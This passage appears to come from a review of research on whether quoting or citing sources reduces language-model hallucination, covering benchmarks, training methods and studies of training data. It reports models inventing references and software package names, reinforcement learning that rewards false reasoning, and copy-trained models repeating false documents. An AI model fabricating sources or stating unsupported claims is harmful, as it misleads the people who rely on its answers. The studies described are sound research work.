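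The model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences reordered each time. Copying individual facts into other documents improved its answers but not its references. Answers and references therefore improved for partly different reasons, even in an artificial setting where the model could have learned each fact from only one document.

### Passive and active indexing

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, extended this approach to real documents, with titles as identifiers. Their benchmark, CitePretrainBench, has about 392 million tokens of text and four sets of questions:

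- ASQA, whose questions need long answers that draw on several Wikipedia articles;
- ELI5, with web pages as sources;
- SciQAG, with short questions about scientific papers;
- RepliQA, with short questions about fictional documents that are newer than the models' original training data.

In passive indexing, the model trains on documents with their titles added at the end. Active indexing adds synthetic exercises in two directions. Each forward exercise has a question about something in a named document, which trains the model to go from a source to its facts. Each backward exercise has a question that draws on several related documents and an answer with a title after each statement, which trains the model to go from facts to sources. The exercises contain about 2.75 billion tokens in total, seven times as many as the documents.

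Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to answer questions with citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. For the two sets of short questions, it is instead the share that name the document the question came from. The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024. Each set has its own measure of answer accuracy, so accuracy is not comparable between rows.

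| Questions | Citation precision, passive → active | Answer accuracy, passive → active |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 24.1 → 30.9 | 21.5 → 27.6 |
| ELI5 | 8.9 → 29.3 | 14.5 → 17.6 |
| SciQAG | 2.4 → 32.6 | 65.7 → 66.6 |
| RepliQA | 2.4 → 24.4 | 24.8 → 31.9 |

The largest gain in citation precision, 30.2 points on SciQAG, came with a gain of only 0.9 points in answer accuracy. Accuracy rose more on ASQA and RepliQA, by 6 to 7 points. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the exercises present the same facts in many forms. If so, the exercises might have improved the answers just as much without titles. In Llama 3.1 8B, active indexing raised citation precision on ASQA by 3.9 points, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

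OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without any of this training, had an even wider gap between answers and citations, scoring 93.0% for accuracy and 0% for citation precision on SciQAG. Both scores make for a somewhat unfair comparison, because the researchers could not restrict its citations to titles in the benchmark, and GPT-4.1 itself graded the accuracy of the answers.

The researchers did restrict their own models in this way, as Khalifa and colleagues had done with identifiers. This prevents one kind of fabrication, references to documents that don't exist. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which up to 91.4% of model-generated references were hallucinated. But a restricted model that can't identify the source must still choose a real title, so it may cite a real document unrelated to its answer.

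An answer about why online communities crumble as they become popular got full marks for correctness, but none of its citations supported it, and three of the five titles cited were the same page about the far right in Canada. In an answer about why so many drugs cause a dry mouth, every citation supported its statement, but the answer never gave a reason and scored zero for correctness. In a check of one model's answers on RepliQA, 6.2% were wrong despite having the correct citation. Another 7% cited a document that supported the answer but was not the expected one, so the precision figures are slightly too low.

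The best models did more than match words in a question with words in a title. For RepliQA, Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity in meaning to each question and its answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. A model trained only on RepliQA still had a citation precision of about 40% on the questions whose titles were least helpful, compared with 56% on those whose titles were most helpful.

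When passive indexing repeated documents with their titles more often, the model's score for naming a document from its full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, but its score for naming the source of its own answer fell slightly, from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the scores were 95.2% and 54.2%. Memorising which title belongs to a text is therefore not enough for a model to cite that text when it answers a question.

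After additional training on RepliQA alone, the model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 56.0% to 50.5%. Training on the same documents without titles lowered it almost as much, to 50.8%, so the narrow range of documents was probably responsible. Answer accuracy on RepliQA was 31.9% for the model that cited from memory, 62.2% when a good search system supplied documents at the time of the question, and 19.8% with a poor search system.

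### Training for factual accuracy directly

A more obvious way to reduce false answers is to reward correct ones. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CorVer, which also uses Wikipedia but does not require quotation. A model writes 16 responses to each question, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the answer key. The program also rewards each sentence according to how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. In a manual check of 700 sentences, 24% of those whose subject and object never appeared together in Wikipedia were correct, compared with 81% of those whose subject and object did so at least 20 times.

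CorVer raised accuracy for all six models on all five question sets tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 53.1% on Natural Questions and from 46.3% to 49.5% on TruthfulQA. But CorVer encourages guessing because it penalises refusals as heavily as wrong answers, so higher accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer false statements. In the reasoning of Llama 3.2 3B, the share of supported facts rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. The responses also contained more facts, so the number of unsupported facts stayed at about 0.25 per response.

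In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to abstain when their answers were inconsistent. In their training examples, a model answers a question, answers a related question as a check, and then answers the original question again. If the two answers to the original question disagree, the example ends with an abstention. The better versions of the method don't train the model on the false answers in these examples, so that it doesn't learn to repeat them.

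On TriviaQA, the best version for Gemma 2 9B reduced wrong answers from 22.0% to 10.0% and correct answers from 77.0% to 74.7%. The trained model abstained on about 15% of questions, including 4.5% that the original model had answered correctly. These studies cannot show whether training a model to quote or training it to be accurate prevents more false answers, because Zhang and colleagues do not report similar counts of correct, wrong and declined answers for Quote-Tuning, and no study trains the same model both ways.

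## Studies that search training data for what models said

Researchers can also test whether quotation helps by searching an unmodified model's training data for the wording of its questions and answers. If matching text made answers more reliable, correct answers should match more often than false ones. So far the relationship between matching and correctness looks weak, and some of the most common outputs are wrong. Researchers have also searched the data for the sources of false answers and found, depending on the task, the correct fact, the same error or nothing relevant.

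### Predicting errors from word counts

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, used two RedPajama models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which their developer had published along with their training data. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of this data in a suffix array, leaving out the books for copyright reasons, and counted how often short token sequences from each question and answer occurred in the indexed text.

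The models answered questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions from memory, and questions from CoQA with a passage to consult. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it did not exactly match the answer key. A looser rule based on ROUGE-L gave broadly similar results. Under either rule, an abstention or a correct answer in unexpected words could count as a hallucination.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a count separates correct answers from hallucinations. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen hallucination, so a useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. For the frequency of a question's wording, AUROC was about 0.6 when models answered from memory, which means the correct answer went with the more familiar question about six times in ten. On CoQA, the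 frequency of the wording had no measurable relationship with accuracy. On all three sets, the probability that the model gave to its own answer was a better predictor than any count.

One of the paper's examples suggests why the counts are so uninformative. The question is which two authors wrote the *Communist Manifesto*, published in February 1848. "Published on Feb" occurs about 12,800 times in the training data, and the three tokens that make up "Manifesto" occur about 1.6 million times. Neither count measures how many documents name Marx and Engels.

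Among less common answers, which tended to be real names, those that appeared more often in the training data were more accurate. But the most common outputs were often hallucinations, which the researchers attribute to memorised or formulaic text. For example, when asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model wrote only "Q:", the mark that opens each question in its prompt. This output appears word for word in the training data but contains no answer.

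Combining the counts with the model's probabilities predicted hallucinations somewhat better than the probabilities alone. In a test where guessing would be right half the time, a small decision tree's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 58.8% to 72.7% on Natural Questions. However, a single cut-off on the model's probabilities already reached 64.2% on Natural Questions, and the results varied widely between runs. The tree that used the counts also used the probability the model gave to the question, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the improvement came from detecting outputs that were obviously not answers, like the one about the Tower of London.

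Of the five-token sequences in the Natural Questions set, 44.4% occur nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens searched, compared with 32.0% for TriviaQA and 24.8% for CoQA. These sequences come from questions written by people, not models, and many are ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". The absence of a short sequence from the training data is therefore poor evidence of fabrication.

### Rare facts

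Counting documents about a fact is more informative than counting the words in a question. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pre-training documents that mention the people, places or things in both a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, across several question sets, corpora and model sizes up to 176 billion parameters. "Long-tail" knowledge is the many facts that each appear in few documents. The paper estimates that models of the time would have had to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer questions about these facts competitively. Retrieval made accuracy depend less on the training data. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on retrieval for rare facts, adds that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones.

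How often a subject appears doesn't always predict errors in newer models. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 on assigning numerical codes to medical concepts. A concept's frequency had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how often the models invented a code for it. But the researchers estimated frequency from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from training data. A condition that doctors often write about may rarely appear next to its code on the web.

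### Three kinds of error

In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected models' errors and looked for their origins. They tested 14 models, most from 2023 and 2024, on 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks. A program split each response into separate claims and checked them against a suitable source, such as the official index of Python packages. On the tasks where it was supposed to answer, GPT-4 hallucinated between 4% and 86% of its claims, depending on the task. The researchers then searched pre-training corpora for some of the errors and sorted them into three types. The last column below is an inference from their definitions, not a result of the study.

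| Type of error | What the pre-training data contains | What quotation could do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The correct fact | Prevent the error, if the model recalls the right passage |
| B | A false statement, or one that is misleading out of context | Repeat the error |
| C | Neither | Nothing, so the model should abstain |

An error can belong to both A and B. For example, news articles in a corpus may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Hawaii while conspiracy websites give it as Kenya.

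The clearest examples of type B were software packages. A Python program loads ready-made code by naming the package that contains it, and models sometimes name packages that are not in the official index. Ravichander and colleagues searched for these names in large corpora:

| Model | Corpus searched | Missing packages whose names occur in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
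| Llama 2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama 2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama 2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

Only OLMo's developers had disclosed their model's training data. For the other seven models, the researchers searched a public corpus that might overlap with the training data. A name that does not occur in C4 may still be in a Llama model's training data, so the true shares could be higher. The samples are also small. For Llama 3 70B, a newly calculated 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 85%.

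The researchers read some of the matching documents and found that a name might refer to a file in someone's own project, a function inside another package, an abandoned package, or code in a different programming language. The code worked where it first appeared. A model that copies the name into another program quotes it accurately but out of context.

Some of the packages aren't really inventions. One name on the list, `rest_framework`, is the correct name for loading a widely used package that the index lists as `djangorestframework`. The check counted it as a hallucination because the names differ. Other entries, such as `my_class` and `your_module`, are placeholders for the user to replace. They are common in programming tutorials, so their presence in a large corpus is unsurprising.

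Errors about US senators were mostly of type A, meaning that the correct fact was in the training data. Ravichander and colleagues asked models whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but models often said yes and named a senator who had studied elsewhere. The researchers sampled 500 of these errors from Llama models and OLMo. For the Llama errors, the senator's actual college often appeared in C4. If the Llama models trained on C4 or similar text, these errors were not due to a lack of information.

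Type B was rare when the prompts asked about a famous meeting between two people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 accepted almost none of these false premises, but OLMo accepted 66%. The researchers took 100 invented meetings from each of three models, OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. The two names seldom appeared together in a document, so the models had probably not copied these stories from the data.

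The criteria for each type differed between tasks, so the results are hard to compare. For senators, type A required a Wikipedia article that gives the right college. For meetings, it required documents that give both people's dates of birth and death, from which a reader could work out that they never met. A corpus could contain those dates but no sentence denying the meeting, and then a model would have nothing to quote in support of the true answer.

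### Knowing a fact without using it

A model can also make an error when it can state the correct fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive detail, and asked models to choose the right scientist. One example describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as choices. They also asked the models about the decisive detail in separate questions, one for each scientist.

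Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think briefly, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases. In 61% of those cases, it answered both separate questions correctly. GPT-5.2, set to think for longer, was wrong in 10.3% of cases and answered both separate questions correctly in 53% of those. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors. Models evidently use a fact from their training data more easily when it is also in the prompt. This suggests that reciting the relevant passage before answering might help, though the experiment did not test recitation from memory.

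Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often the training data associates things, such as relativity with Einstein. They could not measure those frequencies because the developers do not publish the data. They also tested whether the errors simply reflect a bias toward famous people, measuring fame by the views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so fame alone does not explain the errors.

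### Falsehoods that people repeat

A model can also be wrong because it has learned its training data well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer with high probability in the text the model learned from. Examples include GPT-3's answers that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis and that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. The paper contrasts these with an arithmetic error, GPT-3's answer of 14,812 to 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Better learning should correct the multiplication but make imitative falsehoods more likely.

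Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely. They tried their early questions on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 based on what they had learned, without testing them on the model.

GPT-3 with the best prompt was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These figures count refusals as truthful. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

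Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo and GPT-J family was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror. A middle-sized one said that it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest said that you would have seven years of bad luck. Small models were truthful partly because they said very little, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vague answers were impossible.

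Dropping the questions that the largest GPT-3 model got right would make that model look worse than smaller ones even if size had no effect. But Lin and colleagues did not use GPT-Neo or GPT-J to select questions, and that family showed the same trend. They also changed one to three words in each of a set of questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions does not explain the result. However, they did not search any training data for the false answers, although they could have searched GPT-J's, which is public. Their claim that these answers imitate human text is therefore only a plausible inference.

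The result about size comes from models from 2019 to 2021, most of which had been trained only to predict text. Lin and colleagues expected prompts and further training to help more than size, and several newer models had improved on the original scores by the paper's later version. In HALOGEN, larger Llama models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones on four of the six tasks that called for an answer, but showed no such trend on the tasks that called for a refusal.

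The test has also become harder to interpret. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence of contamination, meaning that test material has entered training data. A model could then score well by reciting the correct answers. *DISCO* (2025), which uses TruthfulQA, describes an updated version with 791 questions, from which the original researchers removed outdated ones. They now recommend a choice between one true and one false answer.

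Even when a question offers only two answers, their style can reveal the right one. True answers about myths often contain a denial, so a model could do well by favouring words like "not". *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tries to remove such clues by having a model write false answers that also contain negations and a hedge. This is difficult because denying a myth usually produces a true statement. One rejected "false" answer correctly denied that ostriches bury their heads in sand. Style clues could also affect Quote-Tuning's small gain on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

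### Models that learn their own mistakes

Some of the false text that a model learns was written by the model itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a question and the training program makes the better ones more probable. Many recent models write out their reasoning before answering, but the reward often depends only on the final answer. If the answer is right, training reinforces the whole response, including any false statements in the reasoning.

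In the paper's example, a model first suggests that the highest mountain is in Arizona, then withdraws the suggestion and correctly names Mount Everest. The reward makes the whole response more probable, including the sentence about Arizona.

The researchers trained six open models with roughly 4 to 30 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a set about stories and articles. For each training question with both right and wrong responses, they took a false statement from a response that reached the right answer. They turned it into a multiple-choice question in which the other options were also false, and tested the model on it throughout training. Their measure is

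memorisation score = average recall after training on the statement − recall just before

Recall here is the share of questions on which the model picks its own earlier falsehood. After the training, it rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, but by only 0.17 points for false statements from responses to questions not used in training. Withdrawing a statement made almost no difference, as the scores for withdrawn and uncorrected falsehoods differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. When "None of the above" was the right choice, the models picked it 7.23 points less often after the training.

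The effect also lasted through a second round of training. A standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced it by only about half a point on QuALITY. The effect was strongest for difficult questions, perhaps because the training method gives more weight to a correct response when few responses are correct.

This is better evidence of cause than a search can provide, because the researchers trained the models on some questions and withheld others. But the models also trained on other responses to the same questions, so the comparison shows the effect of training on a whole question, not of the false sentence alone. Choosing a falsehood from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted, although the models did become more likely to write these statements.

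A search of the pre-training corpus would miss this source of error. It could classify a false statement as type C, with no basis in the data, even though the model had learned the statement from text it had generated. OLMoTrace would also miss the source unless its index included the responses from reinforcement learning.

### Invented references in published papers

False text from models, such as invented references, also reaches the documents that later models may learn from. HALOGEN included requests for papers supporting false claims. GPT-4 supplied references for 48% of these requests, and on average a third of the references in each response did not exist.

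Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. The researchers extracted 111 million references and searched scholarly databases for the titles. Some references to real works always fail to match because of formatting errors or database gaps. The share of unmatched references was stable until late 2022 and then rose, and the researchers treat the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated.

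Zhao and colleagues estimate statistically that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. By August, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references in bioRxiv to 1.91% in SSRN. It was larger in fields where the style of the abstracts suggested more use of language models. Most affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the invented ones hard to notice. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

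An audit in *The Lancet* identified 4,046 fabricated references in PubMed Central articles from January 2023 to February 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many for the same collection in August 2025 alone. The difference probably has much to do with method, because the audit checked only references with a standard identifier, which an invented reference may well lack. Both studies show a steep rise in fabricated references. The audit found one in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and in 1 of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

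Neither study proves that a language model produced any particular reference. Badalova and Mayr note that some may come from fraud or from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Removing the references from training data would be difficult. When Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, the most sensitive tool flagged 32 of the 33 with problems, but also 36 of the 71 genuine ones.

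Zhao and colleagues warn that future models may learn these invented references from published papers, though they did not test whether any model has. A model that did would be quoting its training data when it repeated a reference that an earlier model had invented. An exact-match search of that data would find the reference, possibly in a respectable journal. Zhao and colleagues' own method has a similar problem, because it accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it. An invented reference therefore no longer counts as hallucinated once enough authors copy it.

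### Why these searches do not establish cause

The searches show that models tend to be more accurate about subjects that appear often in their training data, and that many of their errors resemble text in that data. These are associations, and as in the prompting experiments, a subject's popularity could make a model both more accurate and more likely to match the corpus. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* also reports causal evidence, but that evidence concerns how many relevant documents a model has seen, not whether its answer quotes them.

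HALOGEN is also limited by searching only for errors. It found that 38% to 72% of the missing package names occur in a corpus, but interpreting this requires knowing how often equally plausible names that no model produced occur there. A word like "container", which is on the list, would appear in almost any large corpus. Searching for correct answers in the same way would show whether a match distinguishes true statements from false ones.

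Even if a model's output matched a long false statement in a training document, that would not show that the model learned the error there. It may have learned a general pattern instead, as the retraining experiments suggested. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues describe their results as correlational, and Ravichander and colleagues call for studies of how adding or removing particular documents would change a model's hallucinations.

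## Experiments with quotation from supplied documents

Researchers who search training data rarely know everything a model could have copied, but when they put a document in the prompt, they know exactly which text the model can quote. They can also put false statements in the document to see whether the model repeats them. These experiments cannot show how well a model recalls its training data, because the text is in the prompt. They do test the other half of the argument for quotation, which is that a model will make fewer false statements if it keeps to its source's wording.

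### Measuring copying from a known document

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured copying with two numbers. Their program starts at the beginning of an answer, finds the longest run of tokens from there that also occurs in the document, and continues after that run. If the runs have lengths f₁, f₂ and so on, and the answer has A tokens, then

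coverage = (f₁ + f₂ + …) / A

density = (f₁² + f₂² + …) / A

Coverage is the share of the answer that matches the document. Density, unlike QUIP-Score, gives extra weight to long matching runs. Suppose the document contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", and each word is one token. An exact copy has a coverage of 100% and a density of 7. An answer whose seven words each match separately also has a coverage of 100%, but a density of only 1. If the model writes 1887 instead of 1889, coverage is still 86% and density is 5.1, so a reader can't use these measures to spot the wrong date either.

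The idea for the study came from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked the words that the supplied documents do not support. Long and colleagues compared six models' answers to 839 questions and found that the models that copied more had fewer unsupported words. But the models differ in many other ways, which could also explain the result. The correlation is also partly built into the measurements, because annotators have little reason to mark a phrase as unsupported if it appears in the document.

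### Training a model to copy

The researchers wrote three prompts to get models to copy more of the document into their answers. The first asks a model to pick relevant sentences from the document and put them in order. The second also lets it add linking sentences of up to 15 words. In the third, one model writes an answer and another suggests how to copy more while keeping the answer relevant and readable, for up to five rounds.

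When DeepSeek-V3 was simply told to keep to the document, its answers scored 71.9 out of 100 on two automatic checks of whether the document supports the answer. Answers made of reordered sentences scored 91.0 but read less smoothly than those from the third prompt, which scored 88.9. The researchers also had a language model compare answers for distorted facts and false connections. They told it to assume that the document was "absolutely correct", so it judged only whether the answers were faithful to the document.

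The second stage uses direct preference optimization, the method used in Quote-Tuning. For each question, the researchers generated three copying responses and three ordinary ones, filtered them for support, copying, relevance and fluency, and had a language model rank the rest. They then trained the model to prefer the top-ranked response. Where the answer key allowed, they also added the expected answer to the best copying response and wrong answers to the other copying responses.

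Training needed only 365 questions with documents, which gave about five pairs of answers each. But much of the gain came from the added answers. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, leaving them out often lowered accuracy almost to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the copying responses also lowered accuracy, so copying seems to have helped, but the overall gain does not measure the effect of copying alone.

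Copying more did not always produce better answers. With Llama 3 8B, a rival method, CoCoLex, reached a coverage of 99% and a density of 50, compared with 84% and 10 for the Copy-Paste model. But CoCoLex's responses contained the expected answer only 17.9% of the time when the models reasoned in writing about a set of science questions, compared with 37.2% for Copy-Paste. Long and colleagues suspect that CoCoLex was reproducing the document without selecting what the question called for.

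### When the document is false

The science questions come from FaithEval, whose counterfactual part supplies documents that support false answers. A model scores a point when it gives the document's answer. After the training, Llama 3 8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method. Since the expected answers are false, the trained model gave a true answer at most 7.2% of the time.

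Higher scores therefore indicate less truthful answers. The 2024 model GPT-4o scored 47.5% on FaithEval, and Llama 3.1 scored 68.5% with 8 billion parameters but 55.2% with 70 billion. Long and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they already know. A user who wants a summary of the document would consider this a failure, but one who wants the answer to the science question would probably be better off with the lower-scoring model.

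The lead over the rival methods is less impressive than it looks, because 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval. The researchers removed those questions from the test, but the rest are of the same kind. ConFiQA is a better check because none of its questions were in the training data. It has true and false versions of each document. The table below shows how often the models gave the answer that the document supports on ConFiQA questions that take several steps of reasoning.

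| Model | What the false documents change | True documents, before → after training | False documents, instruction only → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | One step | 71.2% → 91.9% | 29.2% → 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Every step | 72.3% → 91.2% | 39.0% → 82.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One step | 89.5% → 95.0% | 39.8% → 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Every step | 90.0% → 94.9% | 15.5% → 83.5% |

The same training made the models more accurate when the documents were true and less accurate when they were false. Learning to copy did not teach the models to distinguish true documents from false ones. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reproduce errors in its sources.

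The documents also have to contain a usable answer. PubMedQA asks about the findings of medical papers, and the researchers separated questions that experts had answered alike from those they had at first disagreed about. On the first group, Llama 3 8B reached 86.9% accuracy after training, compared with 75.5% for the untrained model when instructed to keep to the document. On the second group, the scores were 51.3% and 48.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse after training. When experts disagree about what a text implies, the text may not contain a sentence that settles the question.

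Long and colleagues analysed the models' internal calculations, comparing the words each model favoured with and without the document. After training, the models gave more weight to words from the document and less to what they would have written from memory. The researchers infer that the training mainly reduced the models' confidence in their own knowledge. A model that quotes its training data has to rely on that knowledge, which is another reason the benefit might not carry over.

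### Invented documents as training material

Earlier work used false documents to train models to answer from a supplied document. *Hallucination Augmented Recitations for Language Models* (Köksal, Aksitov and Chang, 2023) starts from the problem that a model trained to answer questions about true documents can often ignore the document and answer from memory. If the document supports a false answer, the model can't rely on memory and has to use the document.

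To make such documents, they asked Google's PaLM 2 to write a passage from memory and then answer a question from TriviaQA, 24 times per question. They discarded passages that led to correct answers, and then those that did not support the answers PaLM 2 gave, which left 19,327 examples. One question lists seven novels by Shirley Conran and asks who wrote them. PaLM 2 wrote a short biography of Judy Blume, another novelist, that credits all seven to her. A model that quoted this biography accurately would still give the wrong answer.

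The researchers then trained T5 models on either these false examples or TriviaQA's own, which are true and about four times as numerous. They tested the models on six other question sets with ordinary documents. The 3-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 65.7 after training on the false examples and 62.4 after training on the true ones. Models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters showed similar gains. On TriviaQA itself, training on the false examples instead of the true ones lowered the score from 85.2 to 81.7, but training on a mixture of both avoided this loss and kept most of the gain on the other sets.

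True passages written by PaLM 2 gave an average of 63.6, so machine-written text does not explain the whole improvement. However, only about 10,000 questions had suitable passages of both kinds, so the comparison may partly reflect the amount of training. Some answers labeled false were also defensible. For example, one question had two correct answers, Niger and Tunisia, but the filter counted Niger as false because the answer key gave Tunisia.

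The experiment shows that training on false text can make a model better at reading, which suggests that faithfulness and truthfulness are different skills. It also bears on the suggestion that a model should recite a passage before it answers. PaLM 2 did this, and for thousands of questions at least one of the passages it recited was invented and supported a wrong answer.

### Exact quotations beside free answers

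In the counterfactual tests, the document contains the falsehood, but an answer can also be false when its source is accurate. For example, the 2022 system GopherCite answered that Red Bull gives people wings. Menick and colleagues built GopherCite from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. It receives web pages from Google Search, writes an answer in its own words, and then adds a quotation between special marks, where the program allows only text that exactly matches the page.

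This constraint guaranteed the wording of quotations, but not that they supported the answers. With the constraint and a few examples in the prompt, the original Gopher answered a set of ELI5 questions, and raters judged only 20.7% of its answers to be both plausible and supported. The share was 42.1% when a program instead chose the passage whose wording was most similar to the answer. GopherCite reached 66.9% after training on human ratings, with the best of 16 attempts selected for each question.

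The best version of GopherCite reached 80% on a set of Natural Questions. When it was allowed to abstain on the 30% of questions where its answers got the lowest automatic scores, the figures rose to more than 80% for ELI5 and more than 90% for Natural Questions. These figures are fairly rough because the sets had only 121 questions for ELI5 and 115 for Natural Questions.

The results on TruthfulQA were very different. As noted earlier, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers there were plausible and supported but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 36.9% were plausible and supported but untruthful. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, for example, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a page about *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do this.

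The original Gopher, which gave no quotations, was truthful in 31.0% of cases, more often than GopherCite. Most of this difference comes from answers that said little. Gopher's answers were both truthful and informative in 21.2% of cases, and GopherCite's in 22.2%. Quotation made almost no difference to how often the system gave a useful true answer, although GopherCite's answers sounded better supported and were informative far more often.

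Part of the gap between support and truth may come from how raters applied the instructions. Menick and colleagues told them to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The raters' comments suggest they noticed the problem with answers like the one about firemen but still accepted the quotation as support. For the separate judgement of truth, raters saw TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, which made the falsehoods harder to overlook.

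The GopherCite researchers also warn about selective quotation, where a model could quote a real study in support of a claim without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. A second model that searches for quotations against the claim might reveal the omission, but GopherCite gave only one quotation per answer and did not include a second model of this kind.

### Systems that return only quotations

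GopherCite wrote its own answers, so it could give a false answer even when its source was accurate. VerbatimRAG instead retrieves documents, selects the passages that seem relevant to the question, and shows them to the user word for word. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied VerbatimRAG to more than 114,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, a public library of research on language and computing.

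The researchers call the result "hallucination-free question answering". The term is justified for the wording, because users never see a sentence that a language model composed. The system cannot invent a finding or join halves of two sentences into a new one. It can still choose the wrong text, and the researchers tested how often it does.

They generated 20 search queries from papers in the library and retrieved five sections for each query. Team members read the 100 sections, highlighted the useful text, and found 53 sections irrelevant. The table compares their highlights with the output of three extraction models. Precision is the share of the extracted words that team members had highlighted, and recall is the share of the highlighted words that the model extracted.

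| Extraction model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own model, with 150 million parameters | 65.4% | 45.4% |
| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Small, with a prompt that asks for longer passages | 34.2% | 73.0% |

Even the most precise model took about a third of its quoted words from text that the annotators had not highlighted, and it missed more than half of the text they had highlighted. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 sections. Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. One query was for the number of training examples left after downsampling, which means discarding some examples to balance a dataset. A retrieved section gave many statistics about a dataset but did not mention downsampling, and four of the models still quoted from it. A user who took one of those figures for the answer would be misinformed,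 even though the quotation was genuine.

The system can also fail before it selects any text. The researchers generated one query, about when a particular parsing method treats two sequences as equivalent, from a 1991 paper by Mark Perlin, but the five sections the system retrieved came from four other papers. The annotators still judged two of the sections relevant. From one, a 4,700-character description of an algorithm, they kept a single sentence, which recommends merging "equivalent states" but does not define equivalence. So even the selection that the annotators considered ideal does not answer the query.

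Extraction can remove context in more damaging ways. The researchers' model selects individual words and then joins nearby selections, so a quotation can start mid-sentence. It could in principle reduce "It is a myth that the tower was completed in 1887" to "the tower was completed in 1887". Recski and colleagues do not report such a case. They also do not test whether the papers are correct, and the system would quote a mistaken paper without correcting it.

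The percentages are only a rough guide, because there were just 20 queries and the researchers made the highlights themselves. They also note that judging relevance in a specialised field is difficult and partly subjective, so some of the "wrong" selections may be reasonable.

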